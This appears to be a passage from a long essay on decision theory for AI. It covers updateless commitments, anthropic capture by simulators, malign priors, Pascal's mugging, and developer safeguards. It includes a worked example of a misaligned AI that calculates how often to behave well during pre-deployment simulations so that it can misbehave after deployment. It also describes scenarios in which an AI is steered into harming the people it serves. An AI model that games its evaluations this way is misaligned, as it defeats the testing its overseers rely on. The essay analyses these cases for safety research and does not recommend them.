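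If b is 2%, the AI adopts the policy of refusing, at an expected cost of $40,000. Suppose it then receives a threat. A calculating attacker would have stayed away, so the AI knows that this one is stubborn and will carry the threat out. It still refuses, and suffers $2 million of damage rather than pay $100,000. This is the same kind of loss that it would accept in counterfactual mugging, but larger. An AI that paid would save $1.9 million here, but every attacker who could predict that it would pay would threaten it. Attackers would also profit from pretending to be stubborn, which gains them nothing against an AI that refuses everyone.

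Yudkowsky has proposed accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side expects less from it than from a fair one, instead of always accepting or always refusing. Suppose the AI and the other side are dividing 10 units, and the AI considers 5 each to be fair. If the other side proposes to keep 7, the AI accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, so the other side can expect slightly less than 5.

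| Other side keeps | AI is offered | AI accepts slightly less often than | AI's average result is slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 56% | 0.6 |

The policy works best against someone who learns of it before making an offer, because demanding more than 5 then brings no benefit. Against someone who has already committed to keeping 9, the AI gets about 0.4 units less on average than it would by always accepting.

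This policy also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. If the first AI in the previous example insists on its 6.7 units, the second can accept the remaining 3.3 slightly less than 75% of the time, whereas with rigid commitments the two would never agree. But if the alternative to agreement is a war, failing to agree about a quarter of the time is still terrible.

Another proposal, called a safe Pareto improvement, is meant to make failed bargaining less destructive. The two sides bargain as they would have otherwise, but agree in advance to replace any fight with something less harmful. For example, they might simulate the battle and give the simulated winner what it would have won. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a research agenda on the idea in April 2026. One difficulty is that each side has to establish how the other would have bargained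 without the agreement, and they may disagree about that too.

### Which discoveries should reopen a commitment?

An AI that commits early is likely to overlook something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver, Alice, loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves.

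The other driver can predict Alice perfectly. She commits to never swerving, expecting him to foresee this and swerve himself. But she hasn't considered that he might be "crazy", meaning that he keeps going whatever she does. The possibility occurs to her only when she sees him fail to swerve.

A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan, and if the other driver is crazy, they crash. An open-minded Alice asks what probability p she should have given to a crazy driver at the start, had she thought of it. Never swerving would then have been worth −10p, and swerving if he kept going would have been worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. His behaviour only draws her attention to a hypothesis that her prior should have included. She doesn't treat it as evidence of which kind of driver he is, as she would in ordinary updating.

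A sane driver who foresees that Alice will change her plan once she thinks of crazy drivers can exploit this by keeping going to make her think of them. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. They would rather accept the exploitation, which seems right in this example because, if p should have been 1/2, never swerving loses 5 on average, compared with 1 for swerving.

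An AI might also need to reconsider a commitment to a bargaining strategy. Suppose that, to avoid deadlock, it commits to accepting any offer above 20% before it has considered accepting unfair offers only some of the time. A rival who learns of the commitment will offer it 2.1 units out of 10. If the commitment allowed for new strategies, the AI could switch to the probabilistic strategy, and a rival who predicted the switch would have no reason to offer less than 5.

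The AI therefore needs a clause that specifies which discoveries can change its plan. A narrow clause might allow only new hypotheses and better ways of setting priors. If the AI later concluded that it should not have been reasoning with priors at all, it would still have to follow whatever the best prior recommended, because it had unknowingly made a philosophical assumption permanent. The same could happen with anthropic reasoning. If its definition of a good prior included an SSA update, the AI would keep that update even after rejecting SSA.

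A broader clause would let the AI adopt any change that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. This would avoid locking in today's philosophical views, but nobody knows how to define such a version precisely enough to program it. With this clause, an attacker who can't frighten the AI into breaking a commitment might instead talk it out of one with a bad philosophical argument. The developer would need a test to distinguish philosophical progress from manipulation, and the AI would have to apply that test while someone was trying to manipulate it.

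### Plans that never catch up with the facts

Even an AI that has thought of every relevant possibility can hold on to its prior for too long. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case where Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week. The calculation is the same in the hundredth week as in the first, so a UDT agent that can afford it pays $5,200 a year forever. Demski expects many readers who were happy to pay once to have doubts by the hundredth week.

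A strange prior can also distort the AI's behaviour in ordinary life. In another of Demski's examples, an AI's prior gives a 50% chance to "Lizard World", where lizards generously reward any AI whose policy is to update on its evidence. The AI can see that it is on Earth, but it still refuses every counterfactual mugging there to earn the lizards' reward. A prior broad enough to learn from is likely to include many such worlds. Demski concludes that UDT may fail to learn what decision problem it faces, even though its supposed success in problems like counterfactual mugging depends on having learned this.

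Demski considers a requirement that the AI's prior should lag behind its observations but eventually take each one into account. Such an AI would pay Omega for a while and then stop. The objection is that its earlier self, judging by the original prior, would want to remove this requirement. Demski replies that the objection assumes the original prior deserves trust. Suppose a developer had two candidates for humanity's prior, and using the wrong one would lead to catastrophe. She would want the AI to find out which was right and switch to it, even if the AI had originally calculated that it shouldn't switch.

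*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, makes this proposal more definite. Suppose people want the universe filled with either rainbows or puppies. The AI initially considers these equally likely and will learn which is true within seconds. Under each hypothesis, what happens in the world where the other is true also matters. If people want rainbows, filling either world with rainbows is worth 100. If they want puppies, filling either world with puppies is worth 90.

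Giving people what they turn out to want has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. Making rainbows in both worlds has an expected value of ½ × 200 = 100. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies.

Demski proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they don't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which here means giving people what they want. It departs from this only to follow the policy with the largest product of gains for the two hypotheses. Making only rainbows would reduce the value for the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so the AI doesn't do it.

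One weakness is that two hypotheses with exactly opposite goals can block every improvement, because any gain under one is a loss under the other. The AI then has no reason to prefer any option to its default. A commenter also questioned the example, arguing that making only rainbows is correct if each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight.

Anthropic problems add another difficulty, because the default is the policy of an agent that updates, and such an agent needs a rule like SSA or SIA when copies are involved. An AI that gradually takes all its observations into account also needs such a rule, since its own existence is one of those observations. Making UDT better at learning could therefore bring back the choice of anthropic principle that UDT was supposed to avoid.

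LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary page last edited in May 2026, describes the goal as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The three posts it lists differ on how to decide which changes to allow.

### Is an updating AI any safer?

An AI that updates fully loses no money to Omega's weekly visits or to the fraud, because it never pays either of them. Its weakness, as Armstrong warned, is that its preferences change predictably. This exposes it to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave the AI worse off.

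Suppose an updating AI hears about Omega's game before the toss. It wants to bind itself to paying, so it gives a broker $10 for a contract that fines it $1,000 if it refuses. After the coin lands tails, it no longer wants to pay Omega, so it gives the broker another $90 to cancel the contract. Omega foresaw the cancellation and would have paid nothing after heads. The AI loses $100 after tails and $10 after heads, with no chance of winning the prize.

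An AI that foresaw the second offer could protect itself by buying only a contract that the broker couldn't cancel, much like a Beauty who can bind herself on Sunday. Binding doesn't protect an updateless AI from fraud, because the AI has already bound itself and the danger comes from its prior.

The updateless AI does better than the updating AI only if enough of the askers they meet are genuine predictors. Suppose the updateless AI's prior gives each asker a 5% chance of being genuine. If this is accurate, it gains an average of $152,500 over a thousand encounters. If only one asker in a thousand is genuine, it loses an average of about $95,000. An updating AI with no way to bind itself breaks even in both cases.

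The updateless AI could limit this loss with a policy of paying at first and stopping if the prizes didn't come. It would choose this policy only if its prior allowed for genuine predictors being much rarer than 5%. If it was certain of the 5% figure and treated each encounter as independent, it would keep paying no matter how many times it received no prize.

A developer would also find this exploitation harder to notice than a money pump. She can detect a money pump by adding up the trades, because they lose money however the coin lands. In counterfactual mugging, an AI that correctly pays an honest predictor after tails leaves the same record as an AI that pays a fraud. Both records show a payment of $100 and nothing in return.

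## Could simulated worlds or vast imagined populations take over its decisions?

A UDT agent counts its policy's effects wherever its procedure runs, so anyone who can run the procedure can add to the effects it counts. Suppose an advanced civilisation runs many copies of an AI in simulated surroundings that look just like the original's, and rewards the copies that do what the civilisation wants. The original might then do what the civilisation wants too, even though nobody is simulating it.

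Bostrom calls this anthropic capture. The EA Forum's entry on it, which cites his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes it as a method of control in which an AI that suspects it is in a simulation tries to earn its simulators' rewards. Developers might welcome this if the AI imagined simulators who shared their aims, but it is dangerous if the imagined simulators want something else.

### What the simulators can offer

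Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that an AI runs only once, in the real world. Otherwise it runs once in the real world and 99 times in simulations, and it can't tell these runs apart. A certain act gains g in each simulated run, because the simulators reward it, and costs H in a real run. The real run exists either way, so with total values the policy of acting is worth

½(−H) + ½(99g − H) = 49.5g − H

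An AI that relies on self-locating probabilities first estimates the probability that it is in a simulation. SIA gives 99/101, or about 98%. SSA, with the AI's own runs as the reference class, gives 49.5%.

| How the AI chooses | Value of acting | With H = 10 and g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| UDT, total values | 49.5g − H | Acts |
| CDT with SIA | 0.98g − 0.02H | Acts |
| CDT with SSA | 0.495g − 0.505H | Refuses |
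| UDT, average values per run | 0.495g − 0.505H | Refuses |

The AIs in the first two rows act whenever g is above about 0.02H, and the other two only when it is above about 1.02H. If g is 0, all four refuse, including the one that is 98% sure it is in a simulation. The simulators therefore need to be able to give the AI something it values. For an AI that cares only about keeping the lights on in a real city, g is 0. An AI that wants a high reward signal wherever it runs is much easier to sway, since a simulator can set the signal to any number.

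The AI with total values makes a good trade by its own standards, because the expected gain exceeds the loss. But the people it was built to serve may bear that loss.

One advantage of UDT here is that its choice doesn't depend on how the agent interprets quantum physics. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers a quantum coin toss that decides whether a simulator arises. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, in branches of equal weight. Simulated runs then certainly exist, and they make up about 98% of all the weighted runs in the example. A CDT agent using SSA would therefore switch from refusing to acting just because it had come to accept many-worlds. A UDT agent would not switch, because the policy of acting is worth 49.5g − H on either interpretation.

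### An adviser that predicts for its simulators

An AI that only answers questions can also be taken over. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines people deciding whether to fight an alien neighbour or give in to its demands for territory. They ask an oracle, an AI built to make predictions, how likely their President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

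By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a pivotal moment takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation whose likely purpose is to influence real oracles. It also guesses that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are. It concludes that the simulators will probably show it a disappointed President after a war and a contented one after a surrender, so it predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

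Suppose, with invented numbers, that the President would approve of war with probability 90% and of surrender with probability 20% in the real world, but always approves of surrender and never of war in the simulations. With the runs from the earlier example, an oracle using SIA reports a 2% chance of approval for war and 98% for surrender, while one using SSA reports 45% and 60%, so both favour surrender.

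Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability instead of an expected value. In the real world, the decision affects large parts of the universe, but in a simulation that takes little compute, it affects only what the simulators have set aside. If a good decision is worth R in a real run and 1 in a simulated one, war is worth 0.9R and surrender is worth 0.2R + 49.5, so war is better if R is above about 71. Matolcsi also thinks there is a decent chance that he will soon see a farewell message from his simulators in the sky, but by the same reasoning he would turn down a $100 bet on it, because the money would be no use to him if he won.

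A UDT agent would calculate this way if it values the results as people do. The protection depends on the ratio of the stakes, so simulators could overcome it by running more simulations, or by giving their rewards outside the simulation, in a universe much larger than ours.

The oracle and the people it advises may also disagree about how likely they are to be simulated, because the simulation that takes the least computation contains only the oracle. A farmer who loses his land to the aliens can object that nobody would simulate his whole life just to fool an oracle, so he is probably real. The oracle can reply that the one sentence it has heard from him may be the only part of him that exists.

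Bostrom is more sympathetic to deference. He suggests that simulators and other very advanced civilisations may share norms that humans and their AIs have both moral and prudential reasons to respect, as a guest respects the rules of a house. But the oracle could not ask what those norms were, and it gave away a planet based on a guess.

### Priors that simulators can steer

The example assumed a 1/2 chance of simulators. An AI whose prior favours simple worlds would have to work out that chance itself, and Paul Christiano has argued that simulators could influence the result. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument in detail and calls the universal distribution the "Solomonoff prior".

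The distribution penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program can generate the whole history of a universe. Some simple universes will produce intelligent beings who spread widely and build powerful computers. These beings can work out that people in other universes make predictions with the universal distribution, and that their own universe is one of the programs it includes. They simulate those people's surroundings and write accurate predictions where a short program would read them. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever prediction will lead to the decision they want.

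The true account of our universe isn't necessarily simpler than one involving simulators, because an AI predicting what its camera will show has to specify the camera's location as well as the laws of physics. Suppose our laws take 400 bits and the camera's location takes 300. The simulators' laws take 450 bits, but the simulators have put their predictions in a conspicuous place that takes only 200 bits to specify. Their program is 50 bits shorter, so it gets about 10^15 times the weight.

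The simulators can also concentrate on the cases they care about, which Xu guesses are only one universe in a million to a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. This could increase their weight in those cases by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which makes up for 30 to 40 extra bits.

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later cheats must be longer than one that is always honest. Xu replies that the program only describes a universe and contains no instruction to cheat. The beings who evolve there decide to do that. Another objection is that simulators with opposite aims would cancel out. But a hundred equally influential civilisations could each choose to interfere with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the resources on average. If the resources were vast enough, interfering could still be worthwhile for them.

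A harder problem, which the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, is that no computer can calculate the universal distribution exactly. Beings inside a program therefore can't use the exact distribution or simulate anyone else using it. They would have to approximate it, and the malign prior argument doesn't establish how well an approximation would work.

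In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he once rejected the argument but now sees no obvious logical flaw in it. He changed his mind because a predictor of this kind assigns little probability to running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Observations from a robot's point of view are therefore improbable under its prior, and the hypothesis that simulators take an interest in robots helps to explain them. He still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, evolve life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the distribution probably isn't dangerous in practice.

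Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, points out that years without interference may not teach an AI that nobody is interfering. The simulators can stop each simulation soon after they intervene, then start a new one from the real world's latest history. New simulations with the same undisturbed past therefore keep appearing, however long the real world goes undisturbed. Wyeth replies that a program must also specify the moment of intervention, and few moments have short descriptions, so the AI's expectation of interference should eventually fade. But that expectation could affect important decisions for many years first.

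According to a review published with Xu's post, the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, whether or not it uses the universal distribution.

Dai's theory, UDT, avoids part of the problem because it assigns weights to whole worlds, without asking which observer in them the AI is. The description of our world therefore doesn't have to include the camera's location. In the example, describing our world then takes 400 bits and describing the simulators' world takes 450, so ours gets about 10^15 times as much weight. To change the AI's policy, the simulators would have to offer it about 10^15 times what it would lose in our world by changing.

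This protection fails if the two universes have equally simple laws, as they do in Dai's example. It also fails if the AI takes its forecasts from a separate predictor that simulators already control. UDT would then choose the best policy for a world the predictor had described wrongly.

### Threats from outside the world

Simulators could punish the AI for refusing instead of rewarding it for obeying. In the earlier example, suppose they impose a loss of 1 in each simulated run where the AI refuses, and obeying still means a loss of 10 in a real run. If the simulations exist whatever the AI does, the average loss is 49.5 from refusing and 10 from obeying, so a UDT agent with total values obeys.

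But as with other threats, an agent loses nothing by refusing if the simulators predict the refusal and so never run the simulations. A CDT agent using SIA can't benefit from this, because it treats the simulations as already existing. It expects to lose about 0.98 by refusing and 0.2 by obeying, so it obeys.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the same policy would protect an agent's prior from simulators. Another commenter replies that the agent needs beliefs about the simulators before it can reason this way, and those beliefs come from the prior the simulators are trying to steer. To the agent, a steered belief seems like any other belief about the world. This objection seems right, so the defence can work only when the AI correctly predicts what the simulators would do. It also doesn't work against rewards, since an AI that values a reward has no reason to discourage the offer.

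### Tiny probabilities of enormous populations

Even a small chance that simulators exist can dominate the AI's decisions if they promise enough. Carlsmith describes a Pascal's mugging as a case in which a tiny probability of an extremely large payoff dominates an expected value calculation. Suppose an AI that runs a hospital receives a message from someone who claims to live outside the simulation. If the AI cuts the power to one patient, who will die, the sender will save N people in his own universe. The AI gives this claim a probability of 10^−15. If it values the total number of lives saved and sets no upper limit, obeying is worth

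N/10^15 − 1

With N at 10^18, the AI expects to save 999 more lives than it loses, so it cuts the power.

A prior that favours simple worlds doesn't solve this, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Describing 10^(10^10) people instead of 10^18 might take 20 more bits. That makes the claim about a million times less probable, but it multiplies the population by a number with almost ten billion digits. The AI could reply that if it refused, someone else might save just as many people. The two possibilities cancel only if they are almost exactly equally probable. If their probabilities differ by 10^−20 and 10^30 lives are at stake, the expected difference is still ten billion lives.

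Some people fear that UDT invites such muggings on the scale of the multiverse because it considers every possible world, so conscious microbes or rocks in other universes could outweigh everyone on Earth. The fear is justified for an AI with unbounded total values. In the earlier example, the probability that bacteria are conscious was 10^−20, and there would be 10^25 times as many observers if they were. Careful use of SIA kept the AI from becoming convinced that bacteria are conscious. But if it values each bacterium's welfare as much as a person's, bacteria still matter 100,000 times as much as people in its calculation.

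A CDT agent with the same values would make the same mistake, so UDT isn't the cause. But a UDT agent can't correct the mistake by learning that the imagined world isn't real. Suppose the sender turns his offer into a counterfactual mugging by saying that a coin landed tails and that he would have saved the N people only if it had landed heads. An updating AI that believed him would ignore the offer, but a UDT agent would still count the N people.

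### The price of each defence

The most direct defence is to cap the value the AI assigns to any outcome. If no outcome is worth more than a trillion lives, a promise with a probability of 10^−15 is worth at most a thousandth of a life, and the AI leaves the power on. It could still prefer a 1% chance of saving a thousand people to saving one for certain, which Carlsmith says effective altruists generally endorse. The AI also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be, or the sender could threaten people instead of promising to save them.

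The drawback is that the AI becomes indifferent to losses that leave its utility at the limit. If its utility counts happy people up to a trillion and the universe already holds two trillion, the deaths of eight billion would not change its utility. A utility that rises smoothly towards the limit would make the shift to indifference more gradual, but the deaths would still lower it very little.

Using proportions instead of totals keeps utility bounded but can make everything the AI does look negligible. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the example of an AI that partly values the fraction of regions of the universe that contain a certain object. If only one region in 10^200 has a superintelligence able to make the object, the fraction can never rise above 10^−200, and the AI's other goals outweigh this one.

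A limit must also be surprisingly low to prevent anthropic capture. In the first example, the simulated rewards totaled only 99. With H at 10 and a 1/2 chance that the simulations exist, the AI refuses only if it limits the combined value of everything in them to less than 20.

Another defence is to discount people by how many bits it takes to pick them out, as UDASSA does with moments of experience. Each of N people who are equally hard to pick out then gets a weight of about 1/N, so the whole population counts about as much as one person and the mugging fails. But some people then count for more than others for no good reason. A friend of Matolcsi who accepts this kind of weighting said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it was "a great benefit to our souls", because people near such a landmark are easier to pick out.

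This discount also gives simulators back the advantage they lost under UDT. One simulation in a place with a very short description can outweigh the real world, so simulators no longer need to run millions of them.

The AI could instead care only about what happens outside simulations, which sets g to 0. It would still treat people in a simulation well while everything looked normal, because the same policy applies to them and to real people. If a message from simulators appeared in the sky, the AI would act as though someone had forged it, since only the worlds where it was forged would count. But the AI would need a definition of a simulation, and a careless one would lead it to ignore any conscious digital people that humans created on their own computers.

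Simulators can also get around this defence by rewarding the AI in their own world, which may not be a simulation. An AI that wants paperclips to exist anywhere outside simulations would accept paperclips made there as a reward. Bostrom describes an AI that such rewards probably couldn't influence, because it values only the paperclips it has made itself and discounts the possibility that it is in a simulation.

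He regards this as a drawback. If developers fail to give an AI good values, distant AIs with some concern for humans might be the only ones who could persuade it to spare something for humans. He therefore proposes giving an AI a small additional wish that distant AIs could easily satisfy, such as for each to build a particular data file. In his example, a paperclip-making AI controls 100 billion galaxies and would give some up to get 1% of alien AIs to build the file. Even assuming that very little of what it gives up reaches AIs that care about humans, he calculates that a thousand galaxies would be used to benefit humans, though his formula gives about a hundred. An AI that ignored all offers from outside its world would refuse this one too.

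## Can developers build this into an AI, and what could they do instead?

Every defence against simulators requires the developer to specify something exactly, such as a cap on value or the definition of a simulation. UDT itself requires the developer to specify at least four more things: values that cover copies and other people, a prior, a test for other instances of the AI's decision procedure, and when to stop revising the prior. Beauty could work out her price of 67p because the puzzle supplied all four.

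### What training supplies

Developers don't specify any of these when they train a language model. The model learns to predict human writing, and developers then reward some of its answers over others. The rewards usually come from one conversation at a time, so they can't distinguish total values from average ones. The training text contains arguments for both SSA and SIA, and estimates that may already depend on them, but it doesn't provide a list of possible worlds with weights. It also doesn't identify which other systems run the same procedure as the model. The model has no fixed moment of commitment either, because the next round of training can overturn any policy an earlier version had adopted.

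Training supplies one part of UDT. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so adjusting the weights changes what every copy does in a given situation. A developer who rewards the copies' total results is therefore searching for a good policy for all of them.

A reward for individual results can push the other way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Suppose a developer draws 16 answers from one model, eight of which cooperate, and grades each by its average score against the other 15. Cooperators average 0.93 and defectors 2.07, so training makes the model defect more often. Eventually every copy defects and earns 1, although each would have earned 2 if all had cooperated. If each grade also includes what the opponent earned, cooperators average 3.47 and defectors 2.53,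 so training makes the model cooperate more often.

When researchers trained the open model Kimi K2.6 on games like this with individual grades, its answers became more favorable to CDT, even in abstract discussion. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see, so nobody knows how strong it would be in ordinary training.

### The cost of finding the best policy

A developer who had settled all four entries would still need a way to find the best policy. An AI with two actions and 30 possible observations has 2³⁰ deterministic policies, or about a billion. A language model's observation is everything in its conversation so far, so it has far more than 30 possible observations and could never compare its policies one by one.

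A better search method can't always succeed either. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that the difficulty comes from forgetting. If an agent remembers everything, the time needed to find the ex ante optimal policy grows manageably with the size of the problem. If it forgets, the task is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known fast method. Getting reliably close to the best policy is also hard, even when the agent has only one possible observation. The result applies to copies because a family of instances without shared memory is equivalent to one forgetful agent.

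Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, measured how hard it is to find the best policy on 61 test problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only 28% of them, all fairly small, with a limit of four hours for most problems. Faster methods improve a policy in small steps until no small step helps. These methods handled much larger problems and also found the best policy on the small ones in the main results. But on one medium-sized problem they typically reached a value of at most 0.65, while the solver found 0.69 even though it didn't finish.

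One of the simplest problems shows how such a search gets stuck. An AI with bad aims earns 10 if it misbehaves after deployment and 1 if it behaves. Before deploying it, the developer runs it in a simulation with probability 4/5, and if it passes, runs a second simulation with the same probability. The AI can't tell a simulation from deployment. If it misbehaves in a simulation, the developer never deploys it and it earns nothing. If it behaves with probability p, its expected earnings are

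(10 − 9p)(0.2 + 0.16p + 0.64p²)

The AI does best by behaving about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43. But if its search starts from "always misbehave", which earns 2, it stops there, because an instance that expects to misbehave everywhere else gets 1.8 by behaving and 2 by misbehaving.

An AI with good aims can get stuck in the same way. The 2023 paper proved that the policies that no small change can improve are exactly those that CDT with thirding allows. UDT has an advantage over CDT with thirding because it picks the best of these policies. An AI that searches for its policy in small steps loses this advantage, whatever theory its developer meant it to follow.

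### What current models do

A capable model might still work out a good policy in simple cases. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset that tests part of this ability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 cover the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

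The questions with correct answers have become easy for AI models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. The original study found that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box, and Anthropic later found that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably.

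Scores for attitudes need some care. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* cites a question that asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that the program will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counted as a CDT answer, although someone who rejected CDT could easily say the same.

DTBench scores don't show which anthropic principle a model uses, and there seems to be no systematic test of current models on anthropic problems. The closest is a LessWrong post from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, which informally tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on the Sleeping Beauty problem and Newcomb's problem. All seven gave heads a probability of 1/3 and took only the closed box. According to the post, the wording may have influenced the answers, and the models' stated confidence changed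 when the questions were rephrased.

The post treats this agreement as good news, but the two answers together could be a bad sign. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, and an EDT agent that gives heads a probability of 1/3 counts the second tails waking twice and pays up to 80p for Beauty's coupon. The models may not be reasoning that way, since UDT and FDT also recommend taking only the closed box. To separate the theories, the post used a story in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent avoids smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene, whereas an FDT agent smokes. Every model that answered chose to smoke. Asking the models what they would pay for the coupon would be a more direct test, because a model that planned by policy would pay at most 67p.

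A model's written reasoning may not show how it decides. In the post's version with a prize of only $1,001 in the closed box, DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that, with a 99% accurate predictor, taking only the closed box was worth about $990 and taking both was worth about $1,010. DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took only the closed one.

### Recognising a copy

UDT also depends on a model knowing which other agents decide as it does. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each one how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even against an opponent described as 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70%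 when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity increased further. The cooperation rates are rough because there were only ten samples for each decision, but the differences between models are too large to be noise.

The models were also poor judges of whether the score meant anything. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. Three models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models instead judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they tended to rate it as very similar to their own. An attacker could therefore easily pose as an AI's copy to get it to cooperate.

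Small errors about similarity matter more in large groups. Let b be the probability that another agent changes its policy whenever this one does. Kundu and colleagues proved that, with n agents in a symmetric game, any policy that is stable under this assumption falls short of the best shared policy by at most

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

where R is the gap between an agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With two agents and b = 95%, the shortfall is at most 5% of R. With 30,000 agents and b = 99.99%, it could be as much as 95% of R, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

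Groups of that size are no longer unusual. Anthropic's figure from September 2026 is about 30,000 agents at once. Kundu and colleagues note that when agents meet, they often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the same few leading ones.

### Policy guidance in plain words

A developer can also ask for policy-level choices in ordinary language, for example by telling the AI to consider what would happen if every copy in the same situation did the same thing. One agent that takes an extra gigabyte of memory on a shared system does no harm, but 30,000 agents following the same reasoning take 30 terabytes. With this instruction, each agent notices the combined effect without needing a theory of self-location.

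Written guidance can influence a model through training. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses its constitution, a document describing the values and conduct it wants from Claude, at several stages of training. Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including conversations where it might be relevant. Developers could train a model on an instruction about copies in the same way.

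This instruction would settle less than UDT does. An AI that imagines all its copies buying Beauty's coupon still needs to know whether to add up their winnings or average them, so it could follow the instruction and value the coupon at either 67p or 50p. The AI also has to decide which situations count as the same. If two agents receive slightly different messages, a vague instruction leaves each free to treat its own case as an exception.

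### Hedging between principles

A developer who doesn't trust any anthropic principle might have the AI divide its confidence among several. This works badly if the AI combines the divided beliefs with a single decision theory. With half its confidence in SSA and half in SIA, an AI in Beauty's position gives tails a probability of 7/12.

| Beliefs | Highest price under CDT | Highest price under EDT |
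|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50p | 67p |
| Half SSA, half SIA | 58p | 74p |
| SIA | 67p | 80p |

The best plan is to stop at 67p, but the hedged AI doesn't do this under either theory. It would do better to hedge between complete methods for choosing, such as CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, since both would lead it to stop at 67p.

Hedging also gives an extreme principle a lot of influence over high-stakes decisions. In the Doomsday example, 20% confidence in SSA lowers the loss needed to justify a precaution from 100 times the precaution's cost to about five times. A stricter rule would let the AI act only when the action is justified under every principle, which restores the threshold of 100. But under that rule, adding one eccentric principle to the list could stop the AI from taking sensible precautions.

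Someone also has to choose the weights. If the AI uses SSA or SIA to set them, it has already favored one of the principles it is supposed to weigh. A rule for weighing principles needs its own justification, and people who disagree about the principles will probably disagree about the rule too.

### Barring irreversible acts

A developer could instead let the AI reason freely about anthropics but bar it from taking irreversible actions based on its conclusions. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* gives a general reason for this caution: humanity doesn't have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but it does have to avoid mistakes it can't recover from.

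To apply the rule, the AI could do each important calculation twice, with and without the anthropic step, and refer the decision to people if the answers differ. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of 10C if the series of AIs is about to end. At the ordinary probability of 1%, the precaution loses 0.9C on average. At SSA's 91%, it gains 8.1C. The answers differ, so the AI refers the decision to people. If an engineer finds a real fault that makes the danger 50% likely, the precaution is worth taking in both calculations, and the rule doesn't require the AI to refer the decision.

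This check would miss an AI that follows ADT and cares about the average per AI instance. That AI uses 1% throughout, so there is no anthropic step to remove, yet it takes any precaution that prevents a loss of more than 1.1 times the precaution's cost. To catch it, the developer would have to do the calculation with both total and average values. The two results would agree in ordinary work, where the AI's choice doesn't depend on the number of people or copies, so the extra check would cause few delays.

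It is harder to say which acts are irreversible. An AI that decides against evacuating a town before a flood can't undo that decision once the flood arrives, so a rule that always favours doing nothing can also lead to disaster. Thousands of agents could also take small steps that are each easy to undo but whose combined effect nobody could reverse. A developer would therefore have to apply the rule to the policy rather than to each act, which again requires knowing which agents will act alike.

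The AI may also be unable to identify the anthropic step, because estimates it learned from human writing may already include one.

### Monitoring what a model believes

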